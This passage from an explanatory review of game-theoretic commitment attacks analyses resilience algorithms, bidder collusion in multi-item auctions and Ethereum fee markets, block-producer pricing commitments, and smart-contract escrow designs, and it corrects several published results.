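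Neither definition depends on who gains from the change. When both players choose at the same time, the internet provider game from the first section is not 1-resilient, even though a commitment to high quality would help both of them. So a designer who finds that a mechanism is not resilient still has to work out whether the possible commitments would do any harm.

### What the first player can bring about

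When two players have perfect information, meaning that each sees every earlier move, an algorithm can find the result quickly without building the expanded tree. It computes the inducible region, which is the set of outcomes that the first player to commit can bring about. That player then picks the outcome it likes best.

Call the first player to commit player 1 and the other player 2. The algorithm relies on an operation called *threaten*. For two sets of outcomes *A* and *B*,

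threaten(*A*, *B*) = the outcomes *x* in *A* for which some *y* in *B* gives player 2 less than *x* does.

These are the outcomes in *A* that player 2 would accept if the alternative were the worst outcome in *B*. The algorithm starts at the leaves (the end points of the tree) and works upwards. For simplicity, suppose each point has a left and a right branch, with inducible regions *I*ₗ and *I*ᵣ.

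- At a leaf, the region contains only that leaf.
- At a point where player 1 moves, the region is *I*ₗ ∪ *I*ᵣ ∪ threaten(*L*, *I*ₗ ∪ *I*ᵣ), where *L* is the set of all leaves below the point.
- At a point where player 2 moves, the region is threaten(*I*ₗ, *I*ᵣ) ∪ threaten(*I*ᵣ, *I*ₗ).

At its own decision points, player 1 can choose either branch, so it can bring about any outcome in either region. It can also threaten player 2 with any of those outcomes to make player 2 commit to a leaf it would not otherwise choose. At player 2's decision points, player 1 needs an outcome on one branch that is bad enough for player 2 to drive it to the other.

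We can illustrate this by adding a step to the shop's game. The supplier first decides whether to deal with the shop. If it doesn't, it sells to a wholesaler, and the payoffs are 1 for the shop and 3 for the supplier. Without commitments, the supplier still deals with the shop, because it expects a payoff of 4 from the high price. Suppose the shop is player 1.

After an order, only the high price passes the test, because it gives the supplier 4 and the low price gives it 2. After the shop walks away, only scrapping the goods passes, because it gives the supplier 1 instead of 0.

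The shop decides at the next point up. It can order, which leads to the high price, or walk away, which leads to scrapping. Scrapping gives the supplier only 1, so the shop can threaten it to obtain any leaf that gives the supplier more than 1, which now includes the low price. If the game started here, as it did in the original version, the shop would choose the low price and get 5.

At the top, the supplier chooses between dealing with the shop and selling to the wholesaler for 3. The high price is the only outcome of dealing with the shop that gives the supplier more than 3. Selling to the wholesaler also stays in the inducible region, because the shop could make dealing with the shop worse than 3 for the supplier. The region therefore contains only the high price, which gives the shop 3, and the wholesaler, which gives it 1. The shop chooses the high price, so its attack no longer works.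 If the supplier commits first, it also gets the high price, its favourite outcome, so the new game is fully resilient.

The supplier is safe because the wholesaler's offer is worth more to it than the low price. If that offer were worth only 1.5, the shop could again force the low price.

When no two leaves give a player the same payoff, the inducible region that the algorithm finds consists of exactly those leaves that give player 2 at least its security level, which is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself if player 1 tries only to hurt it. In the original shop game this level was 1, and the wholesaler raised it to 3. So a two-player game of this kind is fully resilient only if no leaf gives one player more than the equilibrium does while giving the other at least its security level. A game is therefore never resilient if both players would be better off at some other leaf than at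 the equilibrium.

### How hard it is to check a game

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a version of the algorithm that allows additional players who cannot commit. They show that it takes time *O*(*mℓ*), where *m* is the number of nodes in the tree and *ℓ* the number of leaves, because it visits each node once and handles lists of at most *ℓ* leaves there. The expanded tree would be exponentially large. To test a two-player game for full resilience, a designer runs the algorithm twice, once with each player committing first.

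(As printed in 2021, their rule for player 2's points can give too large a region when player 2 moves twice in a row. The simplified rule above, from Landis and Schwartzbach, avoids this. With only two players and no ties, computing the security level takes a single pass through the tree, so the speed of the method is not in doubt.)

The problem gets much harder with more commitments, hidden moves or randomising. In the table below, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but may not be able to find quickly. PSPACE is a larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

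| Who can commit | Kind of game | Finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Perfect information | One pass through the tree |
| One player | Two players, perfect information, no randomising | *O*(*mℓ*) |
| One player | Two players, perfect information, with randomising | NP-complete |
| One player | Three players, hidden moves | NP-complete |
| Two players | Perfect information, no randomising | *O*(*mℓ*) |
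| Three players | Perfect information, no randomising | In NP, and perhaps NP-complete |
| Any number | Perfect information, no randomising | PSPACE-hard |

The proof for three players with hidden moves turns a logic circuit into a game. A circuit takes inputs that are true or false and combines them through gates into one output. Deciding whether any choice of inputs makes the output true is NP-complete. Player 1 chooses the inputs at the bottom of the game tree. If the same input feeds into several parts of the circuit, the corresponding points in the tree form one information set, so player 1 must give the input the same value at all of them.

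Players 2 and 3 act as the circuit's gates. Every gate is a NAND gate, whose output is false if both inputs are true, and true otherwise. At each gate, player 3 can end the game with the result "true" or pass the choice to player 2, who can then go to either of the gate's inputs or end the game with the result "false". If an input is false, the payoffs make player 2 go to it. Player 3 dislikes that outcome and so ends the game first, which makes the gate's output true. If both inputs are true, player 2 prefers to end with "false", and player 3 accepts this. Backward induction therefore computes the output of each gate, and so of the whole circuit.

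Player 1 earns 1 if the circuit's final output is true and 0 if it is false. Landis and Schwartzbach explain that player 1 would set every input to true if it could not commit, and the construction ensures that it would then earn 0. With a commitment, it can choose any inputs, so it can earn 1 exactly when some set of inputs makes the output true. Commitments by players 2 and 3 change nothing. The game is thus 1-resilient exactly when the circuit has no solution, so a fast general test for 1-resilience would also quickly determine whether a circuit has a solution. Checking 1-resilience is therefore NP-hard even with three players.

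Each player who can commit adds a layer to the problem. With two, we ask whether player 1 has a commitment that works against every commitment player 2 might make. With three, we ask whether player 1 can commit so that, whatever player 2 commits to, player 3 has a reply that makes the output true. With no limit on the number of layers, the problem is PSPACE-hard. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that it remains this hard even when no moves are hidden, using a puzzle about colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour.

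These results concern the worst case. Many real mechanisms have a regular structure that makes it possible to prove resilience by hand, as Landis and Schwartzbach do for one of the escrow mechanisms in a later section. But the difficulty gives little protection against attackers, because an attacker can check whether a particular commitment works by backward induction if nobody else can commit, while a designer must rule out every possible commitment to show that a mechanism is safe.

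### A threat against a threat

If commitments allow threats, further commitments might cancel them. A game might then be safe when every player can commit but unsafe when only some can. Landis and Schwartzbach investigate this with a three-player example, retold here as a story about a fence. Ida decides whether Kay or Jon will choose its colour. Kay can choose amber or blue, and Jon can choose green or red. The example specifies only how the players rank the outcomes, so the payoffs below run from 3 for each player's favourite to 0 for their least favourite.

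| Colour | Who can choose it | Ida | Jon | Kay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | Kay | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue | Kay | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Green | Jon | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Red | Jon | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Without commitments, Kay would choose blue and Jon would choose green, so Ida lets Jon choose and the fence is green. Nobody can change this by committing alone. Jon and Kay both already get their favourite colour, and Ida's only move is the first one, so committing to it in advance adds nothing.

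Ida can change the result if she commits first and Jon commits second. She announces, "Unless Jon commits to red, I will let Kay choose." Everybody knows Kay would pick blue, which is the worst colour for Jon. He therefore commits to red, and Ida gets her favourite colour.

Kay now has the worst possible outcome, and she would like to help Jon resist. If she can commit before Ida, she can help him by binding herself to choose amber if Ida ever lets her choose. Jon prefers amber to red, so Ida's threat no longer frightens him. Carrying it out would also leave Ida with amber, which she likes less than green, so she drops the threat and the fence is green again. Kay never has to choose amber, although she would have preferred blue if the choice had come to her.

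If Kay commits last, she cannot help. Ida demands that Jon commit to red whatever Kay does afterwards, and says that she will otherwise let Kay choose. If Jon refuses, Kay knows that the choice will come to her. Ida's and Jon's commitments are already final, so she has nobody left to influence and picks blue. Jon foresees this and gives in to Ida. To prevent this, Kay would have to promise amber before Jon decides, but she commits after him.

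Landis and Schwartzbach use the same idea to prove that a *k*-resilient game is also resilient for any smaller number of committing players (downward closure). They start with an attack that works when *k* − 1 players can commit, and let one more player commit after all the others. This player could only spoil the attack by committing to a move it would regret. The attackers can prevent this by requiring their victim to comply whatever the last player does. The last player then has no reason to commit to such a move, so the attack still changes the result, and the game is not *k*-resilient either. The result may differ from that of the original attack, because the extra commitment can give the attackers even better options.

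Their earlier paper on side contracts proved this only for the step from two commitments to one. The general proof is less complete than the theorem's statement suggests, because it assumes that there are no ties and, for simplicity, that only one victim depends on the threat the last player might weaken.

Downward closure means that a designer who has proved resilience for all *n* players does not have to check smaller groups. The designer still has to check the same number of orders, which is 6 for three players and more than 3.6 million for ten. Resilience for smaller groups does not imply resilience for larger ones, since both the shop's game and the fence game are 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

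### Limits of the model

The 2021 model covers only finite games, in which the players choose from a fixed list of moves. Landis and Schwartzbach have since applied the same kind of commitment to games where a price can be any number in a range. They find the attacks by reasoning about each game, because an algorithm that visits every leaf cannot handle a game with infinitely many leaves.

The model also assumes that every player knows the others' payoffs. Landis and Schwartzbach say in their paper on side contracts that this is "false in practice", though players can sometimes make good estimates from what they know about the market. A wrong estimate can leave the attacker worse off. In the original shop game, suppose the shop thinks scrapping the goods is worth 1 to the supplier, but it is really worth 2.5. The supplier then refuses to commit to the low price, the shop's program makes it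 walk away, and the shop gets 0 instead of the 3 it could have had without the threat. A successful threat would bring the shop 5, so it should make the threat only if it thinks the chance of success is above 60%.

A player may have several equally good options. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach exclude such ties, while Landis and Schwartzbach assume in their 2023 papers that the player picks the option that is worst for the others. The second assumption allows some attacks that bring the attacker no profit, including the one on an escrow mechanism in a later section. An attacker who does not care about harming others might not carry out such an attack.

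Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach mostly leave out randomising, so their model can understate what a leader can gain, as it would in the U and D game from the first section. However, *Pure or Unstable* (2026) reports that in almost all finite two-player games where the best commitment is a mixture, that mixture is sensitive to small changes in how the follower responds. Randomising is still useful because a leader can usually protect itself, as in the U and D game, by moving slightly away from the exact optimum and giving up a little of its payoff.

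The model takes the order of commitments as given, which is probably its most important assumption. In the original shop game, the payoffs are (5, 2) if the shop commits first and (3, 4) if the supplier does, so each would pay up to 2 to go first. Real players might spend money on faster connections or bribe whoever decides the order. Testing every order shows whether a race to commit first could matter, but not who would win or how much the players would waste on it.

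Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, avoid the question of order by letting all players commit at the same time. Each player submits a reaction function, which specifies its action for every combination of actions by the others. An outcome can occur only if it is consistent with all of these functions. (A later section deals with players who submit programs that respond to one another's code, and not just to one another's actions.)

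Their model can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player commits to copying the other's action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with these commitments, and the model assumes that the players expect the one they both prefer. If either player switched to always defecting, only mutual defection would be consistent with the commitments, so neither has a reason to switch.

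The predictions are less definite without a fixed order. Gudmundsson and Hougaard find that with more than two players, reaction functions can support a very large set of outcomes. They narrow this set by considering only "safe" commitments, which guarantee a player at least the payoff it could have secured with a fixed action. Ida's threat to let Kay choose would not be safe, because it could leave Ida with blue, her worst colour, while letting Jon choose guarantees her at least green. But an attacker who is confident that its victim will give in doesn't need its commitment to be safe.

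## How can one bidder's commitment wipe out an auction's revenue?

When a seller auctions several identical items, a bidder who commits first can sometimes get one almost free and leave the seller with almost no revenue. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes this attack and applies it to the fees people pay to get transactions onto a blockchain.

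### An offer to share a lottery

Suppose *n* bidders each want one of *m* identical items, and *n* is larger than *m*. In a first-price auction, the *m* highest bidders win and each pays its own bid. The seller breaks ties at random. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that every bidder knows how much each of the others values an item.

Three bidders, who value an item at 6, 8 and 10, compete for two items. Bidder 1 won't pay more than 6, so bidders 2 and 3 each bid just over 6 and win.

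Now suppose bidder 3 can commit first. It publishes a contract that in effect commits it to bid two cents if the other two both commit to bidding one cent, and otherwise to bid just over 6, as usual. If the others agree, bidder 3 is certain to win an item, and the other two tie for the second one. The table leaves out the cents.

| | Value of an item | Usual payoff | Average payoff under the attack |
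|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Bidder 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Bidder 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Seller | | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 17 |

Bidders 1 and 2 both do better by agreeing, so the seller's revenue falls from 12 to three cents. The bids could be far smaller than a cent, since Ethereum's smallest currency unit is worth much less than a trillionth of a dollar.

Bidder 3 threatens only to let the auction go ahead as it would have anyway. *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks* points out that bidder 3 therefore risks little by trying the attack. If anyone refuses the offer or never sees it, bidder 3 still gets its usual 4.

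The bidders could also agree to bid low without contracts, but bidder 2 could easily break the agreement by bidding three cents at the last moment and win for certain. So the attack needs followers who can commit too, and their commitments must be conditional. Bidder 2 commits to one cent only if bidder 1 does the same, so it isn't stuck with a low bid if bidder 1 refuses.

The attack also needs at least two items and three bidders. With one item, the leader would take it and have nothing left to offer the others.

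### Which bidders accept?

The same offer fails if the values are 2, 8 and 10. Bidder 2 can win the usual auction by paying just over 2, for a payoff of about 6, while the lottery is worth only 4 on average. Bidder 2 therefore refuses the offer, and bidder 3 bids as usual.

To find the general condition, number the bidders from the lowest value, *v*₁, to the highest, *v*ₙ. In the usual auction, the winners bid just over *v*ₙ₋ₘ, the highest value among the losers. Suppose the leader's contract guarantees items to *k* bidders, including the leader, and the other *n* − *k* bidders share the remaining *m* − *k* items by lottery. Bidder *j* then has a chance of (*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*) in the lottery. If it would normally win, it accepts when

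*v*ⱼ(*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*) > *v*ⱼ − *v*ₙ₋ₘ,

which rearranges to

*v*ⱼ/*v*ₙ₋ₘ < (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *m*).

Bidders who would normally lose always accept, because they have nothing to give up. The condition is hardest to meet for the bidder with the highest value in the lottery. In the three-bidder example *k* is 1, so the limit on the right is 2. Bidder 2 accepts when the ratio is 8/6, or about 1.3, and refuses when it is 8/2, or 4.

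A single bidder with a very high value could therefore ruin the attack, but the leader can win its support by guaranteeing it an item. Suppose six bidders with values 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 30 compete for four items, and bidder 5 leads. The usual price is just over 7, so bidder 6 normally gains about 23. It would refuse to join a lottery for three items among five bidders, which would give it only 18 on average. Bidder 5 can instead guarantee it an item and let the other four bidders enter a lottery for two. Bidder 4 now expects 4.5 from the lottery instead of its usual gain of about 2, so it accepts, as do the rest, and the seller loses its revenue of about 28. However, guaranteeing an item worsens the odds for everyone still in the lottery, which here lowers the limit on the ratio from 2.5 to 2.

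Landis and Schwartzbach suggest the same treatment for bidders who haven't noticed the attack. These bidders bid as usual, each takes an item, and the others share what is left. But the leader would have to know in advance who they are. If the contract allowed one refusal, every bidder would want to be the one who refused, because a bid of three cents would then win for certain. This probably makes the attack hard to carry out in a large anonymous market, where a single unexpected refusal ends the arrangement.

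The condition also assumes that bidders care only about their average payoff. If bidder 2's satisfaction grows with the square root of its gain, it is indifferent between a certain gain of 2 and an even chance of 8, since √2 equals half of √8. A more cautious bidder would choose the certain gain. So for risk-averse bidders, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

### A leader who would normally lose

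If bidder 1 commits first, it needs a different threat, because nobody fears its usual losing bid. In the 6, 8, 10 example, it can threaten to bid just over 8 for an item it values at 6. If it carried out the threat, bidder 1 would lose about 2, but bidder 2 would get nothing, and bidder 3 would have to outbid bidder 2, leaving bidder 3 with a gain of 2. The lottery is worth 4 to bidder 2 and 5 to bidder 3, so both accept, and bidder 1 gets an item almost free.

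This kind of threat can hurt other bidders as well as the seller. Landis and Schwartzbach give an example in which the bidders' values, multiplied here by ten, are 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Bidder 3 normally gets 5. If bidder 1 threatens to bid just over 5, bidder 3 can get only 2.5 by refusing the lottery it is offered, so it accepts the lottery, which is worth 3.75. Bidder 2 gets about 2.5 with or without the attack. Their general claim that the attack benefits all buyers is therefore true only when the threat is to hold the usual auction.

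In an earlier paper, Landis and Schwartzbach note that bidders can block the attack if enough of them commit to refusing before the leader commits. Bidder 3 would have a reason to do this in the last example, but no bidder would in the original example, because every bidder gains from the attack.

### The price of defiance

Landis and Schwartzbach measure the attack's effect with a ratio they call the price of defiance. It is the bidders' total payoff in the best equilibrium after a successful attack, divided by their total payoff in the worst equilibrium without one. With values of 6, 8 and 10, the ratio is 17/6, or about 2.8.

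This number makes the attack look like a large improvement because it leaves out the seller. The bidders gain 11 in total and the seller loses 12. The overall total falls by 1 because half the time the lottery gives the second item to bidder 1, who values it at 6, instead of bidder 2, who values it at 8.

The loss can be larger in bigger auctions. Landis and Schwartzbach show that if bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the price of defiance with *n* bidders and *m* items is at least about *n*/*m*, which is 1.5 for 150 bidders and 100 items. But counting everyone, the attack destroys about a quarter of the value, because a lottery gives the items to people who value them at 0.5 on average, while the auction gives them to the top 100 bidders, whose average is about 0.67.

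The seller would find it expensive to win the bidders back. In the three-bidder example, the bidders get a total of 17 under the attack, and no allocation of the items is worth more than 18. A seller who offered them a better deal could keep at most 1.

### Why truthful bidding does not help

Economists often recommend second-price auctions because bidders have no reason to lie. With *m* identical items, every winner pays the highest losing bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so no bid does better than its true value, whatever the others bid. In the 6, 8, 10 example, everyone bids truthfully, the price is 6, and the payoffs are the same as before.

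The attack needs only a small change. Bidder 3 promises to bid two cents if the others commit to one cent, and to bid its true value otherwise. Bidder 2 again chooses between a lottery worth 4 and its usual payoff of 2, so it accepts the lottery, and the price falls to one cent.

Truthful bidding is guaranteed to be a bidder's best option only if the other bids stay fixed. If the others bid 6 and 10, bidder 2 can't do better than to bid 8. If they bid one cent and two cents, bidding 8 is also best, because bidder 2 would win for certain and pay one cent. But bidder 3's contract makes the other bids depend on what bidder 2 commits to. Bidder 2 can either bid 8 against high bids or bid one cent against low bids, and does better by bidding one cent. The leader in the U and D game gained from committing to D for the same reason.

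Second-price auctions can have equilibria with no revenue even without contracts. Wang and Tang (2015), in *Optimal commitments in auctions with incomplete information*, mention one for a single item that nobody values at more than 1. One bidder bids 1, everyone else bids 0, and the winner pays nothing. Nobody else can gain by outbidding the winner, because they would have to pay at least 1. A bidder who could visibly commit to bidding 1 might bring this about. However, the others would lose nothing by bidding between 0 and 1 and making the winner pay, so the result depends on how they choose among bids that are equally good for them.

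### When values are private

Wang and Tang mainly study first-price and similar auctions in which two bidders compete for one item and each knows only its own value. The leader commits to a rule that turns its value into a bid, and the follower sees the rule but not the leader's value. This attack does not need a lottery or a follower who can commit.

Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the usual first-price equilibrium, each bidder bids half its value and gets an average payoff of about 0.167. Now the leader commits to bidding half the square of its value, which is always lower than its usual bid. Because the follower faces less competition, its best response is to bid a third of its value. The leader's average payoff rises to 0.203 and the follower's to 0.218, while the seller's average revenue falls from 0.333 to 0.239. The leader's best possible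 bidding rule gives it about 0.22.

The best rules can combine an offer with a threat. The leader bids nothing when its value is low, which encourages the follower to bid low. When its value is very high, the leader sometimes bids more than the item is worth to it, which discourages the follower from competing. In one of Wang and Tang's examples, the leader gives up the item 78% of the time and overbids 4% of the time. It makes up for these losses by winning at a low price when its value is in between.

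A commitment can therefore reduce revenue even when the bidders don't know one another's values. In the example with half the square of the value, the seller loses a little over a quarter of its revenue, rather than nearly all of it.

### Ethereum's transaction fees

Ethereum users compete for limited space in each block. Since August 2021, a rule called EIP-1559 has set their fees. *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026) lists Arbitrum, Base, Optimism and Avalanche among the networks that use variants of it. Everyone whose transaction goes into a block pays a base fee, which the network destroys, and can add a tip for the block producer. The target is a half-full block, so a completely full block raises the next block's base fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%.

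*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021) showed that this usually works like a shop with a fixed price. If the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee, a user needs to add only a small tip to cover the producer's costs. When demand suddenly jumps, the base fee may be too low for a while. More users then want to get into the block than it can hold, and they compete through their tips as in a first-price auction. The attack can remove these competitive tips.

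Roughgarden also proved that no private agreement between a block producer and users can leave all of them better off than the ordinary outcome. This guarantee doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack is an agreement among users at the producer's expense.

The base fee makes the attack harder. Suppose our three bidders are users who each want one of two places in a block, and the base fee is 3. After paying it, they value a place at 3, 5 and 7. The winners in the usual auction tip just over 3, so bidder 2 gets 2 there and 2.5 on average in the lottery. Bidder 2 accepts the lottery, and the producer loses 6 in tips, although the winners still pay the base fee. If the base fee is 5, the remaining values are 1, 3 and 5. Bidder 2 still gets 2 in the usual auction but would average 1.5 in the lottery, so bidder 2 refuses. With these values, the attack fails once the base fee is above 4.

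(The condition that Landis and Schwartzbach print for EIP-1559 implies the opposite, that a higher base fee helps the attacker. It subtracts the base fee from the value of the bidder who is deciding but not from *v*ₙ₋ₘ, as if the highest loser would tip its whole value on top of the base fee. Their own discussion of lost revenue makes the correct subtraction.)

The opportunity may also be brief. In this example, three full blocks in a row raise the base fee from 3 to about 4.3, which is enough to stop the attack. Berger and colleagues report that Arbitrum and Robinhood Chain let their fees rise by up to 20% per second. But faster adjustment makes it harder for users to predict what they will pay. According to earlier work that Berger and colleagues cite, it also makes a different attack, in which block producers manipulate the base fee, more profitable.

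Publishing the contracts also costs money. Landis and Schwartzbach acknowledge in their earlier paper that a bidder who has to get a contract into a block might as well pay for the original transaction. The attackers could get around this by using one contract for many blocks or by publishing it on a cheaper blockchain. The technical obstacles from the second section would remain.

### How often do the values allow it?

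The attack works only if the bidders' values aren't too far apart. In the version published at the AI conference ECAI, Landis and Schwartzbach state two theorems about how often this is true when the values are independent random draws.

The first theorem applies when values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and there are fewer than 53% more bidders than items. The attack then works except with negligible probability, meaning that the chance of failure shrinks faster than 1/*m*, 1/*m*² or any other such power as the auction grows.

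This claim is too strong. Landis and Schwartzbach require the ratio *v*ₙ₋ₖ₊₁/*v*ₙ₋ₘ to be below (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *m*). They use *v*ₙ₋ₖ₊₁ because it is the highest value left in the lottery when the leader has a low value and guarantees items to the *k* − 1 highest bidders. The *i*th lowest of *n* uniform values averages *i*/(*n* + 1), so at the average values the ratio is (*n* − *k* + 1)/(*n* − *m*), which is just above the limit for every *k*. Uniform values therefore typically fall almost exactly on the boundary, and small random differences decide whether the condition holds. For a fixed *k*, the chance that it holds stays close to one half however large the auction is. With 150 bidders, 100 items and *k* = 1, it is about 47%.

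The mistake appears to be in the formula for the distribution of the ratio, *r*. The lemma that Landis and Schwartzbach cite divides by *r* to the power *j*, where *j* = *n* − *k* + 1, while their proof divides by *r* to the power *n*. Since *r* is greater than 1, dividing by the higher power makes large ratios look rarer than they are whenever *k* is above 1.

A leader who knows all the values can do better by trying every *k*. With 150 bidders and 100 items, at least one *k* satisfies the condition about five times in six. The chance that none does shrinks only about as fast as 1/√*m*, and is still about 2% with 15,000 bidders and 10,000 items. So the attack often works with uniform values, but its chance of failure isn't negligible in the sense the theorem requires.

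Uniform values are a borderline case only because they start at zero. If they range from 5 to 10 instead, the highest loser in the auction with 150 bidders has a value of about 6.7, and the highest bidder about 10. The ratio is 1.5, far below the limit of 2.98 for *k* = 1, so the attack almost always works. A base fee of 5 would make the case borderline again.

The second theorem covers bidders whose values follow a Pareto distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high. The chance that a value exceeds *x* is 1/*x*ᵖ for *x* of at least 1, so a larger *p* means fewer extreme values. For any *p* above 1, Landis and Schwartzbach find that the attack works with high probability if there aren't too many bidders per item. The number of bidders the theorem allows rises with *p*, towards 69% more than the number of items.

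This result is much more secure, but it depends on guaranteeing items to many bidders. Take *p* = 2, again with 150 bidders and 100 items. The highest value is typically about ten times that of the highest loser, so the attack is unlikely to work if only the leader has a guaranteed item. If the leader guarantees items to itself and the 39 highest bidders, the highest value left in the lottery is only about 1.6 times that of the highest loser, which is below the limit of 2.2. Random variation will rarely push the ratio above that limit.

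Landis and Schwartzbach think a Pareto distribution is more realistic, since most transactions are small and a few are very large, but they did not test this on actual transactions. The leader would also need to identify the eager users before they bid.

### When the block producer commits first

So far the seller has accepted whatever bids arrived, but a block producer that can commit before the users can earn much more. With values of 6, 8 and 10 and no base fee, it could commit to rejecting every bid below 7.99. Bidders 2 and 3 would each pay 7.99, and the producer would earn almost 16, compared with 12 in the usual auction and almost nothing when bidder 3 commits first.

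Users' one defence is to wait for the next block, whose producer would rather accept a lower price than lose their business. In their 2024 paper on MEV (the profit a producer can make from its control over transactions), Landis and Schwartzbach describe a commitment that removes this competition between producers.

Landis and Schwartzbach compare block producers to vendors who sell identical popsicles along a one-way boardwalk. A buyer reaches the vendors one at a time and wants only one popsicle. Her payoff would be 1 if the first vendor gave her a popsicle for free. Each vendor sets a price between 0 and 1. Waiting for the next vendor multiplies the buyer's payoff by *d*, so if she pays *p* to the second vendor, she gets (1 − *p*)*d*. On a blockchain, the popsicle is a trade, and the price is how much the producer takes from the trader, for instance by buying just before her and selling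 just after. The comparison works because Ethereum picks its block producers up to 64 blocks in advance, so the producers and their order are known.

Suppose *d* is 0.9. Without commitments, the second producer is willing to charge nothing, which would give the buyer 0.9. The first producer can therefore charge at most 0.1, which also gives the buyer 0.9. If the buyer doesn't mind waiting, competition pushes the price down to zero.

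Now the first producer publishes a contract that commits it to charge 0 if any later producer commits to a price below 1, and to charge 1 if they all commit to 1. A rival that refuses to commit to 1 sells nothing, because the buyer can trade with the first producer for free. If all the rivals comply, every producer charges 1, so the buyer's payoff falls from 0.9 to 0 and the first producer takes the full value of 1. The contract also lets the buyer pay the producer directly, which avoids the fees and wasted block space of trading around the buyer's order.

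In this basic version, however, the rivals earn nothing whether or not they comply, so they have no positive reason to do so. The buyer also has no reason to trade at a price of 1. Landis and Schwartzbach propose small bribes to break these ties. The first producer could leave the buyer a tiny gain and pay each rival a little for complying. With many rivals, it could instead pay a single bribe to a complying producer picked at random.

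A buyer who could commit early enough might defeat this with a counter-bribe. A single refusal makes the first producer charge nothing, which is worth 1 to the buyer, so the buyer could promise the second producer more for refusing than the bribe pays it for complying. But in Landis and Schwartzbach's model, the buyer commits last, after the rivals have agreed to the high price.

Who loses therefore depends on who commits first. If a user does, the users can take the producer's tips, and if a producer does, it can take what the users would have gained. In a research proposal funded by the Ethereum Foundation, Landis and Schwartzbach argue that the producer effectively goes first, because users must get their contracts into a block and the producer can leave them out. Users could publish the contracts on a second blockchain, but Landis and Schwartzbach suspected that producers would still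 win and would take so much from users that the blockchain would become "effectively useless".

That prediction goes well beyond what they have shown. The 2024 paper covers only one buyer, whose value everybody knows. A producer also controls only its own block. Users could publish a long-lasting contract in an earlier block, before anyone knows who will produce the later ones, and the producer would then have to respond to it. Producers could do the same, so controlling a block helps them commit first but does not guarantee that they will.

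## Why does one escrow mechanism resist these attacks when a similar one does not?

An escrow mechanism holds a buyer's payment until a trade is complete, so that neither side has to trust the other. Online marketplaces usually provide escrow for a fee. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two smart contracts meant to replace the marketplace. In their model, honest trade is the only subgame perfect equilibrium of both contracts when neither party can commit in advance. When both parties can commit, the seller can make the buyer throw away her deposit under one of the contracts. The other contract is fully Stackelberg resilient, meaning that commitments in any order leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged.

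### A contract that checks the item

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, designed the first contract for digital goods, such as a file whose hash the buyer already knows. The seller publishes the hash and pays a deposit. The buyer pays the price plus a deposit. The seller then sends the buyer the file in an encrypted, signed message.

If the buyer accepts the file, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back. If she disputes it, she passes the seller's message to the contract, which computes the hash of the file. If the file was wrong, the seller loses his deposit and the buyer gets all her money back. If it was right, the seller gets the price and the buyer loses her deposit. The contract burns (destroys) whatever is left of a lost deposit after processing costs, so neither party profits from the other's penalty.

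Suppose the price is 10, the file is worth 15 to the buyer, each deposit is 3, and copying the file costs the seller nothing. In Landis and Schwartzbach's slightly simplified version, the seller first sends the right file or a wrong one. The buyer sees which it is, then accepts or disputes.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Accepts | 5 | 10 |
| Right file | Disputes | 2 | 10 |
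| Wrong file | Accepts | −10 | 10 |
| Wrong file | Disputes | 0 | −3 |

Without commitments, the buyer accepts the right file and disputes a wrong one. The seller would therefore lose 3 by cheating, so he sends the right file. The buyer's payoff is then 5 and the seller's is 10.

Now suppose the seller commits first and the buyer second. The seller publishes a program that will send a wrong file unless the buyer binds herself to dispute a correct one. If she refuses, she receives a wrong file, disputes it and ends with 0. If she complies, she gets a file worth 15, pays 10 and loses her deposit of 3, which leaves her with 2. She therefore complies and disputes a file she knows is correct.

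A larger deposit stops this version of the attack. With a deposit of 6, complying would leave the buyer with −1, so she would refuse and take 0. The threat works only if the deposit is smaller than the buyer's usual gain from the trade, which is 5 here.

However, the original contract also lets the seller send garbage, a string that doesn't decrypt to anything. The buyer then has no evidence of what he sent, and in Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's analysis she loses both the price and her deposit however she responds. With a deposit of 6, refusing the seller's demand now costs her 16, while complying still costs her only 1. Raising the deposit makes both options worse by the same amount, so complying is always better by 15, the value of the file. This is why Landis and Schwartzbach say the attack on the original contract works with a deposit of any size.

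Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their analysis leaves out parties who would accept a loss to hurt the other side, and suggest that larger deposits might help. Against the garbage threat, larger deposits would only increase the damage. With a deposit of 100, a buyer who had already signed would comply and lose 95.

The original analysis, however, doesn't consider a buyer who accepts the garbage, which the rules seem to allow. She would lose the price of 10 but recover her deposit, so the seller's threat would work only for deposits below 15. But this option would create a worse problem, since a seller could send garbage without committing to anything, and the buyer would accept it because disputing would cost her even more.

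### An attack that earns nothing

The seller gets 10 whether or not the buyer files the false complaint. In Landis and Schwartzbach's model, he attacks only because they assume that players are "weakly malicious", meaning that they harm others when their own payoff is the same either way. A seller who cared only about money would have some reason not to attack, since he would lose his deposit if the buyer refused to comply or didn't notice the threat.

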